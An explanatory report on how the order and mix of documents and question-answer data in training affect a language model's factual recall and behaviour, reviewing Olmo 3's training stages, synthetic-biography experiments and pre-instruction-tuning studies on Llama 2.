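# Reading first or dialogue first: how the order and type of training data shape what a language model knows and how it behaves

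## Documents, conversations and the usual order of training

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers usually set the weights in two broad phases. The network first processes a vast body of documents, such as web pages, academic papers and computer code, and then a far smaller quantity of conversations between a user and an assistant. The common view is that the model learns nearly everything it can state about the world from the documents, and learns how to state it from the conversations. Researchers have challenged that view by reversing the order, by shuffling the two kinds of text together, and by training models without a separate reading phase. This report calls the usual order "reading-first training" and an order that opens with conversations or question-answer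 pairs "dialogue-first training", though neither is an established term.

### Predicting the next token

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary; Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model has 262,144 entries. During training an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that in fact comes next, and adjusts the weights so that this token becomes a little more probable. The quantity it drives down is the loss. For a document of *T* tokens:

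$$L_{\text{doc}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position *t* and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6.

Nobody labels the facts in the training documents, so the model learns them as a by-product of predicting text, along with spelling and tone. Suppose an article contains the sentence "The Prince of Wales opened the Forth Bridge on 4 March 1890." Grammar and general sense barely narrow down the year, so the loss on "1890" stays high until the weights encode some association between the bridge and the date.

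The same fact can appear in a conversation, where a user asks when the Forth Bridge opened and the assistant replies that it opened on 4 March 1890. The model still has to predict the tokens of the date, but the cue is now a question instead of the first half of a sentence. The reply also ends after the date, whereas the article would go on to describe the engineers and the tonnage of steel. A model trained only on articles may well continue a question with more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

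### The stages, with quantities

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes the weights, training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so outsiders can see which data was used at each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the following sequence for the 7-billion-weight version that reasons step by step before it answers.

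| Stage | Kind of text | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), some mathematics and encyclopaedias | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web pages and PDFs (about a third), code (20%), mathematics (19%), question-answer pairs (14%), worked reasoning (8%), instructions with answers (6%) | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long academic documents (34%) with more of the midtraining text (66%) | 50 billion tokens |
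| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with answers to imitate | 2.27 million examples |
| Preference tuning | Prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | up to 200,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers a program or a second model can grade | about 105,000 prompts |

All the stages before fine-tuning use next-token prediction and produce the base model, which has not yet learned to converse. Fine-tuning and everything after it are called post-training. Counting examples understates the size of the fine-tuning stage, because a single worked answer can be 32,000 tokens long, but the earlier stages still use far more computing than post-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that the base model took over 90 per cent of their computing. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, perhaps the densest sources of fact in the collection, make up 0.04 per cent of the pretraining text.

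In the last two stages, the model learns from comparisons and scores as well as by imitation. Preference tuning raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one. For Olmo 3, a strong model wrote the better answer and a much weaker model wrote the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score is 1 or 0. A score like this gives the model little new factual information, but it can greatly change which of its possible answers the model tends to give.

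Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept question-answer pairs and chat data out of pretraining. Too little of this text exists to matter among trillions of tokens, and its outsized effect on test scores would have made it harder to compare the other sources. They added it at midtraining, so the model has already seen billions of tokens of questions and instructions when formal conversation training begins. Pretraining also includes some dialogue, because the web is full of forums and pages of frequently asked questions. The filter that graded Olmo 3's web pages was trained on instruction data, forum explanations and chat logs as examples of good text, and the highest-graded pages were included up to seven times in the mix. The usual recipe puts most documents before most dialogue, but rarely separates them strictly.

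### The chat template and the masked loss

A conversation reaches the network as one string of tokens, like any document. A chat template distinguishes it from other text with a fixed pattern of markers that open and close each turn and identify the speaker. Many templates build these markers from special tokens, vocabulary entries that ordinary text never contains. When a person later types a question, the software wraps it in the same markers and adds the one that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues from there, still by predicting the next token.

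What does change is which tokens count. In a document any stretch of text is worth being able to produce, so every token enters the loss. In a conversation developers usually count only the assistant's words. Ahmed (2026), in *Enemray*, gives a small and complete example, the adaptation of Gemma 4 E4B to Hassaniya, the Arabic of Mauritania. Ahmed trained the base model on 11,629 documents (20.9 million tokens of stories, news, essays and poetry) with the ordinary loss. After carrying the result over to the conversational version of Gemma, he trained that on 46,532 conversations with this one:

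$$L_{\text{chat}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_x |T(x)|}\sum_{x}\sum_{t\in T(x)}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The only new element is $T(x)$, the set of positions in example *x* that belong to the assistant's reply. The model uses the user's words as context when predicting the reply, but it isn't trained to produce them. Ahmed explains that the model should learn to respond and doesn't need to reproduce prompts. About half of the 3.0 million tokens in his Hassaniya conversations were targets.

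Masking affects which facts a model learns as well as how it behaves. If a user mentions that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and the assistant replies only with thanks, the loss does not reward the model for predicting the year, as it would if the same words appeared in an article. Some of the poems in Ahmed's collection show the contrast between documents and conversations because they appear in both, first as documents to predict in full and later as the assistant's replies to requests for verse.

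### How to measure knowledge and behaviour

In comparisons of training orders, knowledge means facts stored in the model's weights, and testing for it requires withholding the source text. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) separate closed-book questions, which come without a passage, from questions that include one. A model that finds a date in a passage has shown that it can read, but it may not have stored the date. If a closed-book question is worded differently from the training text that contained the fact, a correct answer counts as extraction, which is a stricter standard than reciting the original sentence.

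A second measure does not require the model to write an answer. The experimenter supplies the question and the correct reply, then measures the probability the model gives to that reply. Ettinger and colleagues use a version called bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. For example, "4 March 1890" is 12 bytes long. If the model gives it a probability of one in 4,096, that is 12 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If the probability is one in eight, that is 3 bits, or 0.25 bits per byte. The Olmo developers rely on this measure for early decisions because small models can improve steadily on it even when they score no better than chance on a multiple-choice test.

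A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some attribute, such as the decade in which a bridge opened, from a network's internal activations. Success shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to get at, whether or not the model would ever state it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work according to which a transformer's activations preserve everything in its input, so the presence of information proves little unless it is also easy to get at. Success can also mislead because a powerful enough probe can learn the facts itself from its training examples.

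Behaviour is what a model tends to do with what it has stored. One part is format, meaning whether a reply keeps to a word limit or uses the layout the user requested, which a short program can check. Another is refusals, which experimenters count both on requests the model should decline and on harmless requests that resemble them. They measure choices by repeatedly describing a situation and recording which option the model picks.

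The two kinds of measure can change independently. Between the end of fine-tuning and the final version of the 32-billion-weight Olmo reasoning model, its score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, rose from 37.0 to 68.1, and its safety score rose from 64.8 to 83.6. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, rose only from 85.3 to 86.4.

### One score, two causes

A model can fail a closed-book question because its weights lack the fact, or because they hold the fact but the model has not learned to give it in answer to a question. Both failures score zero, so the score does not distinguish them. This confound affects nearly all the evidence on the order of training. According to Li and colleagues, a benchmark score depends jointly on the model and on the questions, the prompt, the way the model generates text, and the rule that extracts and marks the answer,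 with noise added.

In Li and colleagues' main example, a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47 per cent to 25.14 after a further round of training on documents, while nearly every other score improved. They read the outputs and found that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The loss calculation had accidentally omitted the token that ends a text, so the model was not being trained to stop. When they restored that term without changing the data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

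The Olmo developers had a similar problem with the chat template. When they put its special tokens into midtraining text, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. When they wrote the same template in ordinary characters, the score was 46.02. The models had begun to emit the special tokens in their answers, which the marking program then could not parse. A drop to 0 was too large to be mistaken for lost arithmetic ability, but a drop to 40 could easily have been.

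Less extreme cases are harder to interpret. Ahmed's adapted model solved 74.4 per cent of a set of programming problems, while the model he started from solved 88.4 per cent. He noticed that the adapted model's solutions were shorter and went straight to the code, whereas the original more often worked through the problem in comments first. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the adapted model reached 87.8 per cent. Ahmed takes this as a sign that much of the gap comes from the model's approach rather than lost coding knowledge. That seems right, but this compares the adapted model with reasoning to the original without it, so the benefit of reasoning could mask some real loss.

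Olmo 3 also allows a comparison on plain facts, using PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The 7-billion-weight reasoning model scores 23.7 and its sibling for ordinary chat scores 14.1, although both started from the same base model and so learned from the same documents. The chat model may have forgotten some of what it had stored, or the reasoning model may retrieve more by writing at length before it answers, but these scores don't show which. In the larger reasoning model, the PopQA score rose from 33.1 to 37.0 with preference tuning and fell to 31.9 with reinforcement learning, while the test usually varies by only about 0.16 points between runs. The model is unlikely to have learned and then lost so many obscure facts in two short stages that had other aims.

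Conversely, having a test's problems in the training data does not always raise the score. Ettinger and colleagues discovered that GSM8K had leaked in full into their midtraining sources, yet models trained with the leaked problems did slightly worse on GSM8K than models trained without them. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the problems in the test.

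Measuring the probability of the correct answer avoids the problems with stopping and parsing, but that probability still depends on how the question is worded. A better safeguard is to train a model to answer questions about one set of facts, then test it on a different set that appeared only in its training documents. If it fails, unfamiliarity with the question format is no longer a good explanation.

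### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a conversational model, LIMA, on just 1,000 examples and turned the common view into a definite claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which subset of formats to use with users. If the hypothesis holds, a small number of conversations late in training can be enough, conversations are a poor place to teach facts, and developers should be able to change a model's behaviour without changing its knowledge.

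Vergara-Browne and colleagues group the supporting arguments by which part of adaptation can be kept small. LIMA needed little data. Other researchers adapted models by training less than 1 per cent as many weights as the model contains, and others left the weights unchanged and got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of fine-tuning, which should not happen if the model already had the ability.

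Part of this dispute is about words, since the original statement defines neither "knowledge" nor "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to replace both with a length. Let the complexity of a task *T* at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, be the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

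The hypothesis then becomes that many tasks which would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one once the pretrained weights are available. This is more exact than the original hypothesis and somewhat different from it. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough. That much plain text is roughly 25,000 words, enough to state a few thousand facts, so a short program may do more than adjust style. Direct experiments are needed to test whether the late stages of training can add facts, and how well the model can use them.

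### The possible orders

Setting aside the finer stages, there are four ways to arrange documents and questions:

- Documents first. The model stores what it can from running text, and learns only later what a question looks like.
- Questions first. The model practises on question-answer pairs and then reads the documents, so that when a new fact arrives the weights already reflect the way people ask for facts.
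- Mixed training, with documents and question-answer pairs shuffled together in random order.
- Question format throughout. From the first step the training text consists of conversations or question-answer pairs, often rewritten from documents, and no separate reading stage exists.

Comparing them fairly is hard because moving a text changes more than its position in the training order. Developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, as a run proceeds. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, it fell to a tenth of its peak over pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues also cite findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. If a fact moves from the last week of training to the first, the model therefore makes larger adjustments when it learns the fact, but then has far more time to forget it.

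## Synthetic biographies: facts a model memorises but cannot use

A model trained on the web may give Abraham Lincoln's birthplace because it read a biography or because the same question appeared on a quiz page in its training data. Nobody can filter out every paraphrase and translation of that question, so tests about real people cannot separate the effect of reading from the effect of practice. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people and questions about them, so they knew everything each model had read, and in what order.

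### One hundred thousand invented people

A program generated 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. It drew the first five independently and at random, from 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 companies. The city of work is where the employer has its headquarters. Apart from that link, knowing one attribute does not help predict another, so a model cannot infer an answer it has not stored.

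In the basic version, each person has a single biography of six sentences, always in the order above. The wording of each sentence is drawn from about 50 templates. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her name appears only in the first sentence, and the others begin with "she". The language model Llama wrote a second, more natural set, with a short biography of each person based on the same facts.

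Each person also has six questions, one per attribute, and only an exact match counts as correct. The models trained on all 100,000 biographies but on the questions for only half the people, and were tested on the questions about the other half. A model that never saw a question about Forger must learn her employer from her biography and the question format from questions about other people.

### The same facts on two schedules

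On the reading-first schedule, a model with 124 million weights trained on the biographies 540 times. By then it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99 per cent accuracy, so it had memorised the biographies. It then trained on the questions. An identical model received mixed training, in which questions made up 80 per cent of the text.

On six questions about each of 50,000 held-out people, mixed training gave 86.6 per cent accuracy and reading first gave 9.7 per cent. On the more natural biographies, mixed training reached 77.7 per cent.

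Even 9.7 per cent overstates how well the reading-first model could answer questions. It got a third of the birth dates right, about 16,500 of its correct answers, but the birth date is the only attribute that always comes straight after the name. For the city of work, always answering "New York" would score 13.7 per cent, or another 6,850 correct answers. The reading-first model almost always failed on the remaining attributes.

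Allen-Zhu and Li ruled out the obvious explanations for the failure. The model answered nearly every question about the people in its question training, so the format was familiar. A model with 682 million weights that went through the biographies 1,350 times also failed. Fine-tuning hadn't simply overwritten the facts, because accuracy rose only slightly with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Extra reading can't explain the advantage of mixed training either. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the mixed one saw each biography only about a fifth as often.

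### Rewriting the biographies

The remedy changes the documents but not the order of training. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model several biographies of each person, with the same facts reworded, reordered, or both. They call this knowledge augmentation.

| Biographies of each person | Order of training | Held-out answers correct | Out of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | Biographies, then questions | 9.7% | 29,100 |
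| One, fixed order | Mixed | 86.6% | 259,800 |
| Five wordings, fixed order | Biographies, then questions | 41% | 123,000 |
| One wording, shuffled five ways | Biographies, then questions | 70% | 210,000 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | Biographies, then questions | 96.6% | 289,800 |

When trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the reading-first model does better than the mixed model trained on one. So the usual order, reading first, doesn't in itself prevent extraction. It fails when each fact has only one source in one fixed form. Variety matters much less for mixed training, whose accuracy changed little as the biographies became more varied.

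Shuffling the sentences in a biography helps only if the model sees the same person's biography in more than one order. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in random order, accuracy fell to 4.4 per cent. Translating biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40 per cent, and repeating the full name in place of "she" also helped. A small model can do the rewriting, because the facts are already in the text it rewrites.

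### Where the model stores the fact

A model can recite a biography without linking the facts to the person's name. While it reads about Forger, training rewards it for a high value of

$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, subject})$$

but a later question calls for

$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name}).$$

The loss does not favour the name over the other clues. Birth date and birth city together allow 13.4 million combinations, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with someone else. A model that linked "Meta Platforms" to "2 October 1996, Princeton" would predict nearly every biography correctly, but it would lack the clues it needed when a question gave only a name. If the sentences come in a different order each time, the employer sometimes comes right after the name, when the name is the only clue available.

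To find out which clue the models used, Allen-Zhu and Li froze them and trained simple probes on their internal activations. One kind of probe used the activations just before each attribute to predict all the attributes still to come. For models trained on a single biography per person, it predicted the employer correctly about 2 per cent of the time until the word immediately before the employer, where accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent. For models trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, it was right nearly every time from the first position, before any attribute had appeared. Another probe used only the activations from the person's full name, and its accuracy closely tracked how well each model later answered questions.

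The probes probably did not learn the facts themselves, since the same simple probe, applied to the same facts, failed on one model and succeeded on the other. The model trained on varied biographies had stored the attribute at the person's name, while the other model had spread it over the surrounding words.

Left-to-right prediction explains only part of the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model that fills in blanks and can look in both directions. It handled birth dates and subjects of study well but struggled with most other attributes. If the missing word is a city and the state is still visible, the state is an easier clue than the person's name, so the model links "Bellevue" to "WA" instead of to the person.

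### Studying to pass the test

The learning curves show that mixed training reaches its high score by an odd route. The model first learns to answer the training questions, and then its predictions on the biographies of those same people improve. Its predictions on the biographies of people who have no training questions catch up only after a considerable delay, and it learns to answer questions about them last.

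Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a pupil who begins with past exam papers and then looks up the answers in the textbook. The probing results suggest that it works because a question contains little besides a name, so the model has to attach what it learns to that name. Biographies of the same people then become easier to predict from the name, and the model extends this way of storing facts to everyone else. Consistent with this, a larger share of questions in the mixture raised accuracy on held-out people, especially when each person had only one biography.

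Allen-Zhu and Li's advice to developers is less consistent. Part 3.1 recommends putting more question-like data into pretraining, while Part 3.2, a companion paper from the same year, describes mixed training as "less practical" than the usual order. Both views are defensible. Mixed training requires someone to write the questions, and for most documents, rewriting the text may bring the same benefit with less work.

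### How celebrities help everyone else

Developers can't rewrite all their training data, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether rewriting only some of it is enough. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. The original people, now the minority group, kept one biography each, with its sentences in random order. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only, then tested it on the minority group.

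Accuracy on the minority rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their own biographies had not changed. On the more natural biographies it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. Probing showed that the minority's attributes were stored closer to their names than before. The model had learned from the celebrities that a name is the reliable clue to a person's attributes, and it apparently applied this to people described in only one text.

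The benefit depends on how similar the texts are. It shrank when the celebrity biographies were shuffled and the minority ones kept a fixed order. When Wikipedia and books replaced the celebrity biographies, the model's English improved, but the model still could not extract the biographical facts.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a partial explanation. They trained models on a modified version of the biographies and observed three phases. A model quickly learns which values are common overall, then stops improving for a while, and finally begins to learn about individuals. During this plateau, it builds the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the point where the model must predict an attribute. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

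The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Seeing those people often lets the model build this machinery sooner, and it can then use it to learn facts about everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues found that celebrities brought comparable benefits for their own models, which never saw the same biography twice. But they suspect that the original experiment amplified the effect by giving everyone else just one biography. The 82-point gain is therefore probably close to the most that celebrity coverage can produce.

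### What extraction still leaves out

In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li tested tasks that require slightly more than repeating a stored fact, and models trained on well-varied biographies often failed. After training on 25,000 examples of the task, a model that could give every person's birth month perfectly still could not tell whether the month was even-numbered. It succeeded if it wrote the month out first. When models had to compare two people's attributes using a ranking of 100 options, their accuracy stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million training examples.

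The models were worse at finding a name from the details. Given a birth date and the other details, they almost never produced the name unless some training text had put the details before it. Neither model size nor the training method made a difference. Rewriting the training text can help a model recall a fact from a name, but being able to do that doesn't enable it to recall the name from the fact.

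### From invented people to real models

These models are tiny by current standards, and they were trained only on formulaic biographies and questions. Questions made up four-fifths of the mixture, a far larger share than in any stage of Olmo 3's training before fine-tuning. The 86.6 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of what a small share of questions would do among trillions of tokens.

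Web text also already contains what the remedy adds, since a well-known fact appears in encyclopaedias, news stories, forums and quizzes, in many wordings and orders, and often as a question. Allen-Zhu and Li use this to explain why models such as GPT-4 answer factual questions well despite the usual order of training. The 9.7 per cent figure therefore does not predict the results of ordinary pretraining. The failure should matter most for facts found in only one source, such as a company's internal manual or the records of a small parish. Even there, it may matter less if the model has read many texts of the same kind whose facts are more widely covered. The next section covers experiments on real documents with Llama 2.

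Developers have partly adopted the remedy. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) notes that they now rephrase knowledge-dense text several times, and some rewrite a whole corpus as instructions with answers. In the paper's experiments, which mixed synthetic biographies into real web text, training for longer barely helped when biographies made up a small share of the mixture. In models with 70 million weights, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster with the inverse of that share. A small model may therefore never memorise a rarely covered fact, let alone be able to extract it.

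The main comparison has held up in larger models. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, fine-tuned three existing models with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights on 10,000 invented people, again with questions about half of them. Mixed training beat biographies followed by questions by more than 38 points on the held-out half, or over 11,000 of 30,000 answers. Both kinds of model had stored the biographies well. The mixture contained 30,000 short question-answer pairs and 10,000 longer biographies, so questions were probably nearer a third of the text than four-fifths. That makes the extreme ratio in the original look less essential. (Zhang's paper cites the original mixed result as 88.6 per cent; the correct figure is 86.6.)

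Zhang and colleagues' explanation is consistent with the earlier probes. They compared a model's activations just before it produces an attribute in a biography with its activations when it answers a question about that attribute. For a person's job, the two were similar enough for successful recall in 76 per cent of cases after mixed training, and in 20 per cent after the two-stage schedule. The exact cut-off deserves some caution, because they chose the directions in which to compare activations partly to separate successes from failures. But a simpler test supports the same explanation. A probe trained on questions could read many of the missing answers from the two-stage model's activations on the biographies, but not from those on the questions.

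These results concern facts added to existing models by fine-tuning, and the biographies were still synthetic. Zhang and colleagues did not test how models recall what they learned in pretraining.

Mixing formats can also weaken recall. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models of 35 million weights on 15,000 invented people, a number chosen because a model of that size struggled to memorise them all. Trained on biographies alone, the model completed 83.8 per cent of the facts in biographical text. When it also trained on questions about the same facts, that fell to 18.8 per cent, while its accuracy on questions was close to 100 per cent. Biographical recall was higher, at 51.5 per cent, when the two formats used entirely separate vocabularies, which prevented any sharing between them.

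Howe and Wingate measured how well the model completed biographies, whereas the earlier test measured answers about people the training questions didn't cover, so their finding doesn't contradict the 86.6 per cent result. It suggests that a very small model can learn the questions at the expense of the documents, though they acknowledge that the effect may disappear in larger models.

Even large models store facts that they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point, typically about 100 words. They counted it as known if the model correctly answered four questions about it without the article, two in the original direction and two in reverse. The strongest models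 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts tested.

Models had more trouble recalling obscure facts, much as one would expect from the biographies. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-visited. It could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 per cent of the encoded obscure ones. Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. When models such as these reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly.

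A result from Calderon and colleagues fits less well. They found no significant difference in any of 104 tests between questions that kept close to Wikipedia's wording and natural rephrasings. In large models, losing the surrounding passage or reversing the direction therefore seems to matter more than a change of wording. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training order, because all 13 models had already been through their developers' full training, and nobody outside those companies knows how often each obscure fact appeared in it, or in what form.

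## Questions before documents: teaching Llama 2 new facts

In the biography experiments, mixed training succeeded where reading first failed. The random mixture put some questions before the matching biography and some after it, so either order could be responsible for the success. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) separated the two orders in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*. They used real text and two versions of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Both versions were already pretrained, so the experiment tests adding facts to a model that can already read and answer questions.

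### Articles about new films

To find facts that Llama 2 was unlikely to know, Jiang and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles in the category "2023" and kept the opening section of each. A language model then wrote roughly five questions with short answers for each article, and had to name the article's subject in every question. In the main test, which uses films, Llama 2 can practise on 1,720 articles and their questions. It also trains on 256 test articles, but never on the roughly 1,260 questions about them. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from details such as punctuation.

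The article on *Oppenheimer* shows why this is hard. A sentence partway through reads "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" and doesn't mention the film, while the question is "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" As with the invented biographies, the model can use the words just before the answer to predict it during training on the article, but the question gives it little besides the title.

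### The perplexity curse

Researchers often convert the loss on a document into perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L_{\text{doc}}}$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. At a perplexity of 1, it gives every correct token a probability of 1, so it can recite the text. Jiang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the test articles ten times, which brought its perplexity close to 1. The model still answered only 27.6 per cent of the questions about the articles correctly, a result the researchers call the perplexity curse.

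Strict marking accounts for part of the shortfall. Even when given the relevant article, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.2 per cent and the 70-billion-parameter model 78.2, so a score in the seventies is about the most one could expect from memory. Llama 2 did far better than the small models trained only on biographies, probably because its pretraining text already contained many questions with answers.

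Once a model's perplexity has reached 1, it is a poor guide to how many questions the model can answer. Among models that reached this point, those trained with more passes through the articles or a higher learning rate usually answered more questions correctly, until the learning rate became too high. But they also forgot more of their earlier knowledge, as measured on an older set of questions about Wikipedia.

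Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) found in *Where is the answer?* that how well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on where the fact appears in an article. They trained the conversational version of Llama 2 on a mixture of film articles and questions. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 40.9 per cent of questions about an article's first sentence, 6.3 per cent of those about the second, and 8 to 12 per cent of those about later sentences. The 70-billion-parameter model correctly answered 65.3 per cent of questions about the first sentence and 22 to 28 per cent of those about the rest.

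Opening sentences may simply contain easier facts, such as the director's name. To test this, Saito and colleagues moved the first sentence of every article further down and retrained the model. Its accuracy on questions about that sentence dropped. Perplexity on the whole article was still almost 1, but perplexity on the moved sentence alone, without the text before it, was higher the later the sentence had been placed. The model had learned to produce the sentence as a continuation of the text before it, and a question doesn't include that text.

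Saito and colleagues partly remedied the perplexity curse without changing the order of training. They replaced some of the tokens the model reads with random ones, while still training it to predict the original text, so that it could rely less on any particular earlier word. Accuracy, averaged over positions, rose from 14.9 to 30.4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 31.7 to 46.2 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one.

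### Eight schedules compared

Jiang and colleagues changed the order instead. In the table, "practice" means the 1,720 film articles and their questions, and the scores are the percentages of test questions the model answered correctly without the article.

| Training | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions (the usual order) | 30.3 | 46.4 |
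| All articles and practice questions, mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions, then practice articles, then test articles | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Practice questions mixed with practice articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Practice questions, then the same questions mixed with practice articles, then test articles | 48.1 | – |

Jiang and colleagues call the approach pre-instruction-tuning. The second-to-last row is their standard version, and the last row is a refinement that they report only for the smaller model. In their abstract, they report the refinement's 17.8-point lead over the usual order.

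Asking questions first is not enough by itself. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.6 per cent when it practised on questions and then read the test articles, which is below its score with the usual order and only a point above its score with no practice. The usual order has an advantage because it includes the practice articles. Without them, it gave the same model a score of 27.1 per cent. But with about 1,260 test questions, chance can easily shift a score by two points, so differences this small don't mean much. Questions alone did help the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 8 points higher than with the test articles alone and 3.3 points higher than with the usual order.

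The smaller model's large gain came from training on practice questions together with the articles that answer them. Training it on all the questions and then all the practice articles helped little, because it forgot the questions while training on the articles. Its accuracy on the practice questions fell from almost perfect to 30 per cent. Keeping the questions in the mixture raised accuracy on the test films from 32.5 to 45.4 per cent, even though none of the practice material was about those films.

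Mixing all the training data together, including the test articles, gave the smaller model about 60 per cent of this improvement over the usual order and the larger model about two-thirds, so much of the gain doesn't depend on putting the practice first. Doing the practice first, separately from the test articles, added roughly another 6 points for both models.

### Reversing the order

In a mixture of questions and articles, the model may learn from either first, so Jiang and colleagues fixed the order for each practice film. When the model saw three copies of a film's questions and then three copies of its article, accuracy on the test films was 38.2 per cent. With the order reversed, it was 27.2 per cent, no better than with no practice.

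In another experiment, the model went through all the films three times, with each film's questions next to its article in every pass. Putting the questions first gave a score of 45.9 per cent, and putting the articles first gave 43.2. The gap is probably smaller here because questions that follow an article in one pass also precede it in the next. The refinement that reached 48.1 per cent also supports putting questions first. It adds a stage of questions before the mixture, and the score was only 44.4 when that stage came after the mixture.

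Three further checks on the 7-billion model rule out simpler explanations:

- The usual order might do badly because the model forgets the test articles during the question stage. Keeping those articles in that stage left the score at 30.2 per cent.
- The model might benefit just from reading more about films. Practice articles without questions, followed by the test articles, gave 26.9 per cent.
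- The questions might only indicate which words in an article are important. Jiang and colleagues gave the words that appear in answers twice the weight of the others in the loss, and this made little difference.

The amount of practice matters, though. After one pass through the practice mixture, the model scored 33.3 per cent, only 3 points above the usual order. After three passes it scored 45.4 per cent, the figure in the table, and ten passes added only a point more. The usual order included one pass through the questions because more passes generally made its results worse.

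### How practice could change later reading

Jiang and colleagues propose that a model which has learned how people ask for facts stores facts from later documents differently. Questions are simple, whereas an article combines many facts in connected prose. Suppose the model has learned from a question that Jennifer Lame edited *Oppenheimer*. When it then trains on an article about the film, it already links the title to the editor, and the sentence about editing can strengthen that link. Over many films, it may learn to store what it reads under the film's title. It would then learn more easily from an article about *Barbie*, even if it had never trained on a question about that film.

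The reversals are good evidence for this, because the material was the same and only its order changed. The account also fits the probe results from the biography models, where successful models had stored facts at a person's name. But for Llama 2 the only evidence is test scores. Nobody in this experiment examined the activations to see whether the facts about the test films were stored nearer their titles.

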